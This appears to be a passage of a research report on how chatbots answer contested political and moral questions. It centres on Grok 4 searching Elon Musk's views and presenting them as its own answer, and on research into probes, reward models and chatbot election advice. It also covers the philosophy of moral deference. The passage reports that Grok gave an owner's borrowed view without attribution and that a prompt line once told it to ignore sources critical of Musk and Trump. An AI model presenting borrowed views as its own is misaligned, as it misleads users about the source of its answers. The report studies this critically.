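xAI responded within days. On 13 July, a comment in Grok's system prompt said that forming preferences from the public statements of its developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, the company explained on X that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Since it knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to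 align itself with the company".

xAI also added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. If a user asked about such preferences, Grok should "provide your own reasoned perspective". As Willison recorded, a separate change told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values" on questions about its identity or preferences, and to avoid searching for the answer. That change dealt with another embarrassment. Users had asked Grok for its surname, and it had searched the web and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

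These instructions tell Grok where not to get an opinion, but they assume it has one of its own. If it doesn't, the phrase "your own reasoned perspective" is a request to produce one on the spot.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for the searches would be a secret instruction to follow Musk's views, and xAI had put a line protecting him in Grok's prompt before. In February 2025, users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Fortune reports that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a new employee from OpenAI and said that Musk wasn't involved and that the company had removed the line.

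Willison doubts that a secret instruction was to blame this time, because Grok readily recited its prompt, which allowed it to do so for anyone who asked. He guesses that Grok can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it often looks up Musk's views when asked for its own. But the prompts xAI has disclosed aren't a complete record. Willison later pointed out that the company had blamed some of Grok's antisemitic posts on a line missing from its published prompts.

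In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggests that Grok misread "Who do you support?" as "Who does xAI leadership support?" If so, it was sensible to look up Musk's views, and the mistake was answering "Israel" without saying whose view that was. On xAI's account, Grok instead adopted the company's view as its own answer. That is a borrowed view, one that a speaker takes from someone else and gives as their own.

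Both accounts explain why "Who should one support?" produced a different kind of answer, because that question isn't about anyone's existing view. Ringer's explanation fits the "Palestine" run less well, since Grok searched there for its own past statements rather than its owner's. Willison's explanation fits both runs if he is right that Grok searches for opinions previously expressed "by itself or by its ultimate owner".

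Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok" rather than caused by its prompt. xAI's promise to fix the underlying model gives this some support, because changing the prompt would have been enough if the prompt had been the only cause. Kellogg suggested that the attempt to build a very truthful AI had led it to believe that its values must match Musk's, although he said it wasn't clear how.

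Grok's own explanation was that Musk is influential. That is hard to reconcile with Howard's run, in which 54 of 64 citations were about Musk, because many other influential people have taken a position on Israel and Palestine. TechCrunch also cautions that summaries of a model's reasoning don't show with perfect reliability how it reached its answer. Grok might have answered "Israel" even if it hadn't read anything by Musk.

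Willison's explanation fits the known runs best, and xAI's statement largely agrees with it, but neither shows what happened in training. xAI might have rewarded answers that matched Musk's views. It might instead have rewarded searching on controversial questions, and the model might have applied that habit to a question about itself. Or the training text, which presumably includes many articles linking Grok to Musk, might have been enough without any special reward. All three would lead to the searches Willison saw. xAI hadn't published a system card, the technical document in which AI companies usually describe a new model. Running the question hundreds of times with the company's name changed, and again with the search tools removed, would help separate the effects of the name and the tools, but it wouldn't reveal what xAI had rewarded.

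### What an answer key can't teach

The Grok case is easier to understand once it is clear how little a reward for true answers says about questions with no agreed answer. Suppose a developer rewards a model for its answers to 1,000 factual questions, which human graders mark against an answer key. The graders took the key from a good encyclopedia and copied its 20 mistakes. The developer's chief executive has commented publicly on 50 of the questions and agreed with the key each time. Several policies, or patterns of answering, would earn a high score:

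| Policy | Score on the 1,000 questions | Answer to "Should euthanasia be legal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 980 (98%) | The true answer, if there is one |
| Say what the graders think | 1,000 (100%) | Whatever most graders think |
| Say what trusted sources say | 1,000 (100%) | Whatever those sources favour |
| Say what the developer says, and follow trusted sources when it has said nothing | 1,000 (100%) | The chief executive's view |

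A model that tells the truth loses 20 points, because the graders mark it down wherever they are wrong. Correcting the answer key would remove that penalty, but if the encyclopedia's mistakes were corrected too, all four policies could score 100%. Better grading would therefore not teach the model to prefer telling the truth to the other three policies.

A training target is underspecified when several policies satisfy it equally well but give different answers to other questions. A developer can rule out some of these policies by adding questions on which the chief executive has said something false, so that a model loses points for repeating the falsehoods. But the model could still learn to follow the evidence on questions that graders can check and the chief executive's opinions on those they can't. Adding more factual questions that graders can check would not expose this, because the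 model would answer them from the evidence.

The four policies only describe patterns in a model's answers, and a model needn't contain any of them as a rule. Raters' scores for answers to contested questions also affect what a model says about euthanasia. Those scores reflect what the raters like, even if the whole process is called "truth-seeking".

An instruction in a prompt to seek the truth leaves the same gap. It doesn't specify whether a model asked whom it supports should weigh arguments, consult experts or look up its owner's opinions.

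### A case that researchers could prove

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that one method meant to find the truth inside a model was underspecified in this way. The method, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), trains a probe on a model's internal activity without giving it any correct answers. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the answer to a clear-cut question.

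For each question, the probe gives one number, p, to the version that ends in "Yes" and another, q, to the version that ends in "No". Both lie between 0 and 1, and training tries to minimise this penalty:

(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part is zero when p and q add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second part discourages the probe from giving both versions a probability of one half. For "Are cats mammals?", a probe that detects truth gives p = 1 and q = 0, and the penalty is zero.

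Farquhar and colleagues point out that any other yes-or-no feature of the questions does equally well. For example, a probe that detects only whether a question mentions an animal gives p = 1 and q = 0 for "Are cats reptiles?", so the penalty is again zero, though the answer is no. The proof shows that such probes have a perfect score, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on things like the prompt and which features stand out most in the model's activity.

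The researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. First they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many instead detected which word had been added. Then the researchers added a character named Alice to the prompts, describing her as an expert whose answers everybody copied and giving her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive.

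In a subtler test, the prompt didn't give Alice's answer to the final question. It showed that she sorted texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

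These results don't prove that the model represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film experiment the probe might have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. The prompts also heavily emphasized Alice's opinion, and a model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the emphasis was even stronger. Still, the researchers expect language models to represent what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, because this helps to predict text on the internet. If so, a model may represent what Musk thinks as well as what is true, and a search for consistent answers could find either.

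Training the probe on correct answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers can label only what they themselves think is true. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues used a probe for the more modest task of identifying which side a model takes on a political question, rather than which side is right.

### Training on facts and scoring opinions

In a related experiment, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four sets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The 12 models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement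 on the same topic. Eleven of the models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

Political content in the facts doesn't explain this, because the researchers found very little, about 2% in one set and under 1% in the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements used similar phrases, by training a basic program that processes only three words at a time. Similar phrasing may explain the result for the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but it doesn't fit the results for the other three sets.

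Left-leaning statements may have scored higher because more of them were accurate, at least on subjects like climate change, where one party is more likely to dispute the science. But the lean was also strong on labour unions, and it weakened or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Science can't settle whether a state should execute murderers. The reward model still scored the two sides differently, because it produces a number for any sentence, and Fulay and colleagues couldn't identify what determined those scores.

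If a developer used such a reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot could acquire political leanings from a process that rewarded only facts. Fulay and colleagues didn't train such a chatbot. They also used a language model to write the political statements, which may have introduced its own biases.

Later studies suggest that the training chatbots receive after their initial training on text adds to a leftward lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that chatbots' policy recommendations for the United States were mostly left-leaning, while models without that later training leaned left less strongly. Another language model judged which recommendations were left-leaning, so the result partly depends on where that model places the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models trained to follow instructions mostly landed in the libertarian-left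 quarter of a political test, but it warns that this doesn't prove every model has a stable preference.

Training doesn't always make a model lean left, because the result depends partly on what the training rewards. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* included Rightwing GPT, a model built to be conservative, which mostly gave conservative recommendations. The usual rewards may still tend to push models left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will inevitably lean that way.

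### Do models share their makers' outlook?

Grok's searches made its owner's influence visible, but a developer can also influence a model's answers without any search. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from several regions. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, without asking for an opinion. They then showed the same model its description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

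The ratings varied with both the language used and the developer's region. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Chinese models answering in Chinese gave more favourable ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini and an early version of Grok were at opposite ends of the range, with Gemini favouring figures associated with equality and sustainability, and Grok favouring those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

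The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, though neither company is known for sharing Musk's politics, so that contrast fits the companies' reputations less well than it seems to. The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence supports. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. A Chinese model might favour Chinese leaders because of the text it learned from, the raters who scored its answers, the law, or a deliberate choice by the company, and only the last of these is a case of a model learning to say what its developer says.

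The result also doesn't show that these models were thinking of their makers. Grok 4 looked up a particular person's opinion, but a model can also absorb the outlook of its training text without connecting it to anyone, in which case a user would have no searches to inspect.

### The user's view as a guide

When a question has no answer key, a model may also base its answer on the user's opinions, as the earlier tests of agreement with users showed. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) show how much one stated opinion can matter in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, a study of the Japanese general election of February 2026. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties an imaginary voter should choose. They varied the voter's gender, district and type of area, and usually added one opinion on one of 12 issues. They tested each model on 1,100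 voters a day, four models for seven days and one for five, for a total of 36,300 observations. All the models could search the web.

Adding a single opinion changed the chance that a model would recommend a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. This isn't necessarily flattery, since a voter who asks which party suits her should get an answer that depends on her views.

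The refusals show that a user's opinion can let a model choose a party without having a political view of its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to choose in 66% of cases when the voter had stated no opinion, but almost never when she had. GPT-5 Mini declined in 55% of cases without an opinion, 16% with a left-leaning one and 21% with a right-leaning one. However, one opinion about nuclear power gives little basis for choosing among 11 parties, so something else must also have affected the choice.

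### Sources that happen to be open

When the voter's opinion was left-leaning, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points. Yet on every issue where the Communists leaned left, at least one other party, most often the Social Democratic Party, held the same position, so matching opinions to parties should have spread the recommendations more widely.

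Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which websites the models could access. The Communist Party runs a free website that includes its own newspaper, *Akahata*, while many large Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, the models almost always classified the big newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they often classified *Akahata* as news too. That label is partly right, because *Akahata* publishes news articles in the usual format, but it also represents a party's interests.

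Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* says that the results "are driven by which sources models can access", but the study's own follow-up only partly supports this. When the researchers repeated the experiment in March 2026 with web search turned off, the preference for the Communist Party weakened substantially in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. In GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, it was as strong as before or slightly stronger.

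Newer models also kept the preference without the web. The table gives the increase in the chance of a Communist recommendation when the voter expressed a left-leaning opinion instead of none:

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Each figure is based on only 100 imaginary voters, four of whom had stated no opinion, so small differences mean little. But live searches can't be the whole explanation. The models may have learned to associate left-wing opinions with the Communist Party from their training text, which could include pages from the same open website. In that case, accessible sources would still have shaped the advice, but during training, where their influence is much harder to trace.

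Two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast used the same model, but one could search X as well as the web, so comparing them isolates the effect of X. Adding X reduced recommendations for the two parties the model suggested most, by 1.4 points for the governing Liberal Democrats and 1.0 for the Communists. Reiwa, a smaller party on the radical left, gained the most, at 1.9 points. These changes were small, but they occurred with the same model and the same voter opinions.

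Open sources can also influence a model that refuses to recommend anyone. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. It wouldn't choose a candidate, but it summarised what the candidates claimed to care about without checking their records. A careful reader can see that these are campaign claims, but Hall complains that the voter then has to work out alone which of them are true, though the model could have looked up a candidate's voting record.

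### Later changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has since moved away from asking Grok for its own perspective on questions of value. A collection of prompts kept by elifuzz (2026) includes one for Grok 4.2, dated 17 February 2026. It says that Grok doesn't follow any single ethical framework and so couldn't itself answer a "normative, values-based question". Grok should present the relevant perspectives without favouring any of them. It may help users decide how to vote according to their own values, but it shouldn't "blatantly endorse" parties.

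The February prompt also keeps a narrower version of the July fix. When someone asks for a personal opinion on a contentious political topic "that does not require search", Grok must not look for or rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok. A question about a current war may well require a search, so the rule might not cover the case that prompted it. However, the prompt still requires all answers to come from independent analysis.

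Changing a model's prompt can change its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" moved its answers to the right, especially on government and economics. A business version without the public prompt gave more neutral answers. xAI described Grok as committed to being "maximally truth-seeking", but that description didn't determine which political answers it gave.

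It is harder to be sure that an instruction will have only the effect its author wants. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. Stating a value in the prompt reduced harmful answers in some studies, but in others models didn't act on the stated values or resolved conflicts between them in unexpected ways. The line about Musk is therefore evidence of what xAI wanted in February 2026, but only testing can show whether Grok follows it.

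Even a model that obeyed its prompt perfectly would avoid only the authorities the prompt names. A model told not to consult Musk could still take its answer from a partisan voter guide, as Grok 4.7 may have done in the Convovo study, or from a party newspaper.

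## Is it honest to answer with an authority's view?

Most people know that the Earth orbits the Sun only because somebody told them, and nobody expects them to name a source when they say so. A model that took its view of euthanasia from its developer, a panel of ethicists or an opinion poll would also be passing on someone else's conclusion. Whether that is honest depends partly on what the user thinks the answer is based on.

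### Knowledge at second hand

Jennifer Lackey, who invented the creationist teacher Stella, also argues in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011) that speakers sometimes shouldn't assert something even though they know it. Bird and Hills discuss her best-known case in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (2024). Matilda, a cancer specialist, has the day off when a patient's test results arrive. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient, Derek, that he has pancreatic cancer.

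Matilda's knowledge is second-hand because it comes entirely from Nancy, and isolated because she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey thinks a specialist should be able to explain a diagnosis at least in part, so Matilda shouldn't state this one flatly. Similarly, someone shouldn't flatly call a restaurant excellent if he is relying only on what one friend told him. If a colleague asks what he thinks of the food, "It's excellent" suggests that he has eaten there.

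Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, replies by changing the story so that Nancy is a fellow specialist who sits in on the appointment. Matilda knows no more than before, but it no longer seems wrong for her to give Derek the news, because Nancy can answer his questions. Benton concludes that the problem isn't how Matilda knows. Derek got what he wanted if any good specialist's opinion would do, but if he wanted Matilda's own, she misled him about whose opinion he was hearing.

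Bird and Hills see nothing wrong with Matilda's statement, and they point out that science and medicine would stop working if experts could assert only what they had checked. A blood specialist who trusts a laboratory's routine analysis may tell a patient that he is anaemic. When an expert seems to have cheated her listeners, Bird and Hills blame the expectations that come with her role. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager named Smith testifies to a congressional committee that the space shuttle Challenger broke up because an O-ring seal failed. He has neglected his job and knows this only from a co-worker. Bird and Hills compare him with Jones, an engineer who cites the same failure while testifying about the design of a nuclear plant. She also knows of it only from colleagues, but nobody would feel cheated, because the committee didn't call her to explain the Challenger disaster.

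Under both replies, a model can state ordinary facts it learned from others. A user who asks how many people die by euthanasia in the Netherlands doesn't expect the model to have counted them. But a user who asks "What do you think?" is asking for the model's own assessment, as the committee was asking for Smith's. When Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views and then answered "Israel", it gave a false impression of where the answer came from, whether or not the answer was right.

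Benton also notices a tension between two of Lackey's judgements. Lackey approves of a paediatrician who tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism, although grief over his own daughter's diagnosis has shaken his belief in the evidence. Yet she criticises Matilda, who believes and even knows what she says. Lackey seems to care more about whether speakers grasp the evidence than about whether they believe what they say. By that standard, a model that can set out the evidence on euthanasia safeguards does well even if it believes nothing, and one that relies only on its owner's word does badly.

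### Taking a moral view on trust

Bird and Hills limit their defence of second-hand assertion to science and medicine. They suggest that in ethics it might be important for people to reach their own judgements, and that a speaker might need to understand why a moral claim is true before asserting it. Philosophers have argued about moral deference, the closely related practice of accepting a moral claim because someone else says it is true.

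Alison Hills's standard example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that it is, and believes her. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that Eleanor might gain knowledge this way but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what follows for a similar case, such as wearing leather. Hills values understanding because it helps people judge new cases and lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he acts rightly, but in her view his action has no moral worth. She makes exceptions for children and for adults whose own judgement is badly biased.

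Philip Nickel also ties the fault to missing understanding, while Robert Hopkins holds that a person has no right to a moral belief unless she is aware of the reasons for it. Sarah McGrath, who set out the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), compares moral deference with deference to experts on geography, which people readily accept. She argues that if there were moral facts that were equally hard to discover, deferring to a moral expert should seem no stranger. Since it does seem stranger, moral realists need to explain why.

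Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is a special problem. Her example is an engaged couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain from one answer and don't trust their own judgment. More reflection might only help them talk themselves into taking the money. Some people are also better at noticing unfairness or bullying, often because they have had more practice.

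Sliwa explains the discomfort about Eleanor differently. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so a different reliable friend might have told her the opposite. She would be in the same position if she owned a painting that some experts attributed to Monet and others called a fake. Picking one expert and believing him would be unreasonable, even though the question has a factual answer.

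Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. If a friend is more likely than I am to know whether my plan would wrong someone, and I ignore her because I want to work it out myself, I put that person at greater risk for the sake of my own moral achievement. The argument is strong when one person really is more reliable. Enoch grants that deference can seem "fishy". *A plea for moral deference* lists that word beside "unacceptable", the harsher term used by Hills and Hopkins.

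### When a model defers

If a model adopts its developer's view of euthanasia, Hills's criticism of Eleanor doesn't fully apply to it. A capable model can usually explain a view and apply it to new cases, so it has some of the abilities Eleanor lacks, although it didn't use them to reach its answer. It is also unclear why a user should care whether a model's actions have moral worth, since she wants good advice and a true account of where it came from.

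Sliwa's defence applies more easily. If human raters have trained a model to flatter people, its own judgement may be poor, and it would do better to rely on a sounder source. But the developer would have to be a sounder source on euthanasia, and because informed people disagree about it, it is hard to show that anyone is. The model might have adopted the opposite view if another company had built it, just as Eleanor might have if she had asked another friend.

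Sliwa also imagines Eleanor as a teenager desperate to fit in, who wants to know what her friends think about eating meat rather than whether it is wrong. xAI explained Grok's searches in a similar way, describing the model as trying to align itself with the company.

### When people defer to a model

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. As Hills explains his view, a person who relies on moral testimony may know what is right and do it, but Howell worries about her character. If she gives to the needy only because the app told her to, she may not feel any concern for them, and her belief that she should give may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills replies that the missing feelings and connections could develop later, so trusting good advice might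 be a first step towards virtue.

People already take moral advice from models, often without paying much attention to the reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In the first, participants read advice written by a model but attributed to either an AI or a human philosopher. They rated the human as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In the second, a real model first gave participants either sensible or irrelevant advice, and the quality of that earlier advice made no difference. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

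These results suggest that a model can't make its influence harmless just by adding good arguments, though they don't show that people would adopt a model's view of euthanasia, on which many already have firm opinions. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give listeners moral understanding when they and the speaker treat it as a joint effort, but the listener then has to do some of the work.

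*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement, even when the AI is more accurate than human experts. A user can follow this advice only if she knows how much the output adds to the evidence she already has. If she has read Musk's posts about a war and then asks a model that copies them, she will mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

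### Deference without facts

People defer to doctors because doctors are right about illness more often than patients are. If there is no fact about whether euthanasia should be legal, nobody can have a better record of being right about it. A speaker who still adopts someone else's answer must have a reason other than that person's expertise, such as loyalty, obedience or a wish to belong.

Hills raises two objections to this explanation of what is wrong with moral deference. The first is that testimony can be useful even without knowledge, because it might pass on beliefs that are true or better justified. If there are no moral facts, moral beliefs can't be true, but some could still be better supported than others. A doctor who has studied the Dutch records, for example, has a better-informed view than someone who has misread them. That is a good reason to trust the doctor about the records,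 but a weaker reason to adopt the doctor's view of the law, which also depends on how much weight the doctor gives to a patient's choice.

Her second objection is that people who reject moral truth should stop making moral judgements instead of making up their own minds. This works against anyone who says Eleanor should trust herself because there are no moral facts, but it doesn't give Eleanor any reason to trust her friend.

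Expressivists have a better reply. Sliwa notes that Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist, accepts that we can have reason to adopt a norm because someone else finds it credible. Suppose a calm and thoughtful friend has nursed dying patients. I might reasonably expect to share her attitude to euthanasia if I had her experience, which is a reason to give it weight now. That reason depends on how I would feel if I knew more. A user would need similar grounds to think she would come to agree with the head of an AI company.

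A relativist can point to facts about what each standard implies. A Catholic who wants to know whether her Church permits a particular treatment should ask someone who knows its teaching well. But that person's expertise doesn't show that a Hindu or an atheist should adopt Catholic standards. A model could therefore defer to a theologian about Catholic teaching, but the theologian's knowledge wouldn't settle which standard to apply to a user who hasn't mentioned one.

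Realists can say that some people have better records on moral questions than others, such as those who opposed slavery when most educated people accepted it. But such a record is hard to apply to open questions, because the early opponents of slavery included both devout Christians and secular reformers, whose successors often disagree about euthanasia. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference arouses suspicion because people usually defer to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, a realist can explain the suspicion without giving up moral facts, but she has little reason to defer on a question like euthanasia.

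Somebody who is unsure whether there are moral facts keeps part of the reason to defer. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.5 to there being such facts. If there are, she expects to judge hard cases correctly 60% of the time, and she expects her adviser to do so 80% of the time. Her chance of reaching a true answer is then:

- on her own: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- by following the adviser: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

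Enoch's argument about risk would still favour following the adviser. But the advantage of doing so comes entirely from the 80% figure, and a model that adopts its owner's opinions has no evidence for one like it.

### Deferring to a majority

Majorities raise a different issue, because people have reasons to accept the result of a vote even if the majority is wrong. If a country holds a referendum on euthanasia, fairness gives the losers a reason to accept the result as law, since everyone's vote counted equally. But fairness doesn't require them to change their minds or pretend that they have, so they can comply with the law and still say that it is wrong.

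A model that told everyone "Euthanasia should be legal" because 60% of adults favour it would go further than fairness requires and would also influence the next vote. A vote is a fair way to settle a disagreement partly because people bring their own views to it, and a chatbot that repeated the last result to millions of voters would make that result harder to overturn.

A realist might add that majorities tend to be right. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that this can follow from simple assumptions. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the figure falls to about 26%, so you can rely on the argument only if you already know that voters are better than chance on the question. The votes also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if many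 voters had asked the same chatbot.

### Which authority could a model follow?

When a user asks a model about euthanasia, the developer, a group of experts, a majority and the user each have some claim to influence a different part of the answer.

| Authority | What it may know better | Other reason to follow it | Limit of its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model is for and how it tends to go wrong | It is responsible for the product and may decide which tasks the model takes on. | Owning a model gives no insight into euthanasia. |
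| Experts | The evidence, the arguments and which positions contradict themselves | Few users have time to study the question as closely. | They disagree about the law, and someone has to choose between doctors, lawyers and philosophers. |
| Majority | What most citizens want | Fairness, when a country has to settle on one law | Fairness requires people to accept the law, but they needn't agree with it. |
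| User | Her own values and circumstances | The vote or the medical decision is hers. | She may be asking because she wants to test her opinion. |

The case for answering from the user's own values is strongest when she asks what suits her. If she says she cares most about personal choice and wants to know which bill fits that, the model should reason from her values, and both of them know it is doing so. But if she asks whether euthanasia should be legal, and the model guesses her politics and agrees, it is presenting her own view to her as if it were independent support.

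Of the authorities a model might defer to, the developer has the weakest claim to be right about euthanasia, though it has the most power over the model's answer. It may still tell the model not to discuss the subject, just as a newspaper may tell its weather forecaster not to discuss politics. But its authority over the model's work doesn't make its opinions a good source of answers about euthanasia.

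### Spokespersons and borrowed views

A spokesperson can speak for an authority without deceiving anyone. A press officer who says "The minister thinks euthanasia should be legal" needs to know what the minister thinks but doesn't have to agree. Her listeners know she is speaking for the minister and can judge the view with that in mind. But if a friend asks what she thinks, and she gives the minister's view as her own without believing it, she is being dishonest.

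Scientists sometimes speak both as experts and on behalf of a wider scientific effort. Bird and Hills describe the televised briefings that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. Colleagues and other organisations had produced most of his information, and he couldn't have checked all of it. He was speaking in both roles, so viewers had no reason to think he had collected the infection figures himself.

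Few people who ask ChatGPT about euthanasia think they are hearing OpenAI's official position, so a model giving its developer's opinion would have to say whose opinion it was.

It can be hard to tell when a view is borrowed. A woman with Catholic parents may oppose euthanasia because of her upbringing, but the view is her own if she has thought about it since and would change her mind for a good reason. One useful test is whether her answer would change if her parents changed their minds and she learned nothing else. Researchers could test a model similarly by showing it invented posts in which its owner takes the opposite side. If its answer flips, it was borrowing the owner's view.

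This test would miss an opinion that the developer had trained into the model, because the model would keep giving the same answer after the developer changed its mind. The model also might not be able to report where the opinion came from. Only the developer knows what it rewarded in training, so the developer would have to disclose that.

### What naming the source repairs

A model that says "My developer's chief executive thinks euthanasia should be legal" is reporting someone else's view, which is honest if the model has good grounds for the report. The user knows whose opinion she is hearing, and if she has already read the executive's posts, she won't mistake the answer for a second, independent opinion. The model has to say whose view it is in the answer itself, because a user who reads only the answer "Israel" has no reason to open the panel that showed Grok's searches.

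A vague attribution helps less than a specific one. "Reportedly" works in Benton's sentence "Amia reportedly went home early" because the listener can suppose that someone saw her leave. "Euthanasia should reportedly be legal" is baffling because the listener needs to know who says so. "Many people think euthanasia should be legal" is only slightly better, since many people also think the opposite.

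Naming the source doesn't give anyone a reason to trust it. If the chief executive has no special insight into euthanasia, an AI that openly reports his opinion is honest but not much help to someone deciding how to vote. It also hasn't answered her question, which was whether euthanasia should be legal.

Giving reasons can also create a false impression. Suppose a model adopts its owner's support for legalisation, finds three arguments for it and writes, "I think so because of these arguments." The arguments may be good, and the user can weigh them. But the model would have found three arguments against legalisation if its owner had opposed it, so the arguments are not why it answered "yes". The model could accurately say that others have given these arguments for legalisation.

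A model could also name its source every time and still mislead people through its choice of sources. If it answered every question about euthanasia by accurately reporting the same campaigner's opinion, millions of users would hear only one side. Some might discount the opinion once they knew whose it was. But participants in the first study by Landes and colleagues gave no less weight to advice from a source they trusted less, so knowing the source may not change how far users follow an answer.

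## What do present rules tell models to say, and is it honest?

Several companies and the US government have published rules on how models should answer contested questions. OpenAI even uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the specification for the models behind ChatGPT, the company tells its models to treat different kinds of question differently:

- **Facts** ("Is the Earth flat?"): rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
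- **Taste** (a user likes anchovy ice cream and asks what the model thinks): chat casually and respect the user's taste.
- **Morality** ("Should euthanasia be legal?"): describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance.
- **Fundamental human rights violations** ("Is genocide justified?", "Should slavery be legal?"): clearly state that these are wrong.

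OpenAI also wants its models to answer plainly when a question has "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

These rules are defaults, as is OpenAI's rule against lying. A user, or a company that builds its own app on an OpenAI model, can override any of them with an explicit instruction. (OpenAI calls such companies developers, but this report calls them app makers to avoid confusion with the developer of the model.)

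The version with these examples dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't mention any change to the treatment of moral questions, or a rule about claiming or denying opinions, though such a rule would fit in the new section. OpenAI admits that its released models don't fully follow the *Model Spec*, so users may get answers that differ from the company's examples.

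### Denying an opinion

OpenAI's rule against lying forbids models, by default, from making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It also forbids white lies. If a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, the model may not assure him that she will.

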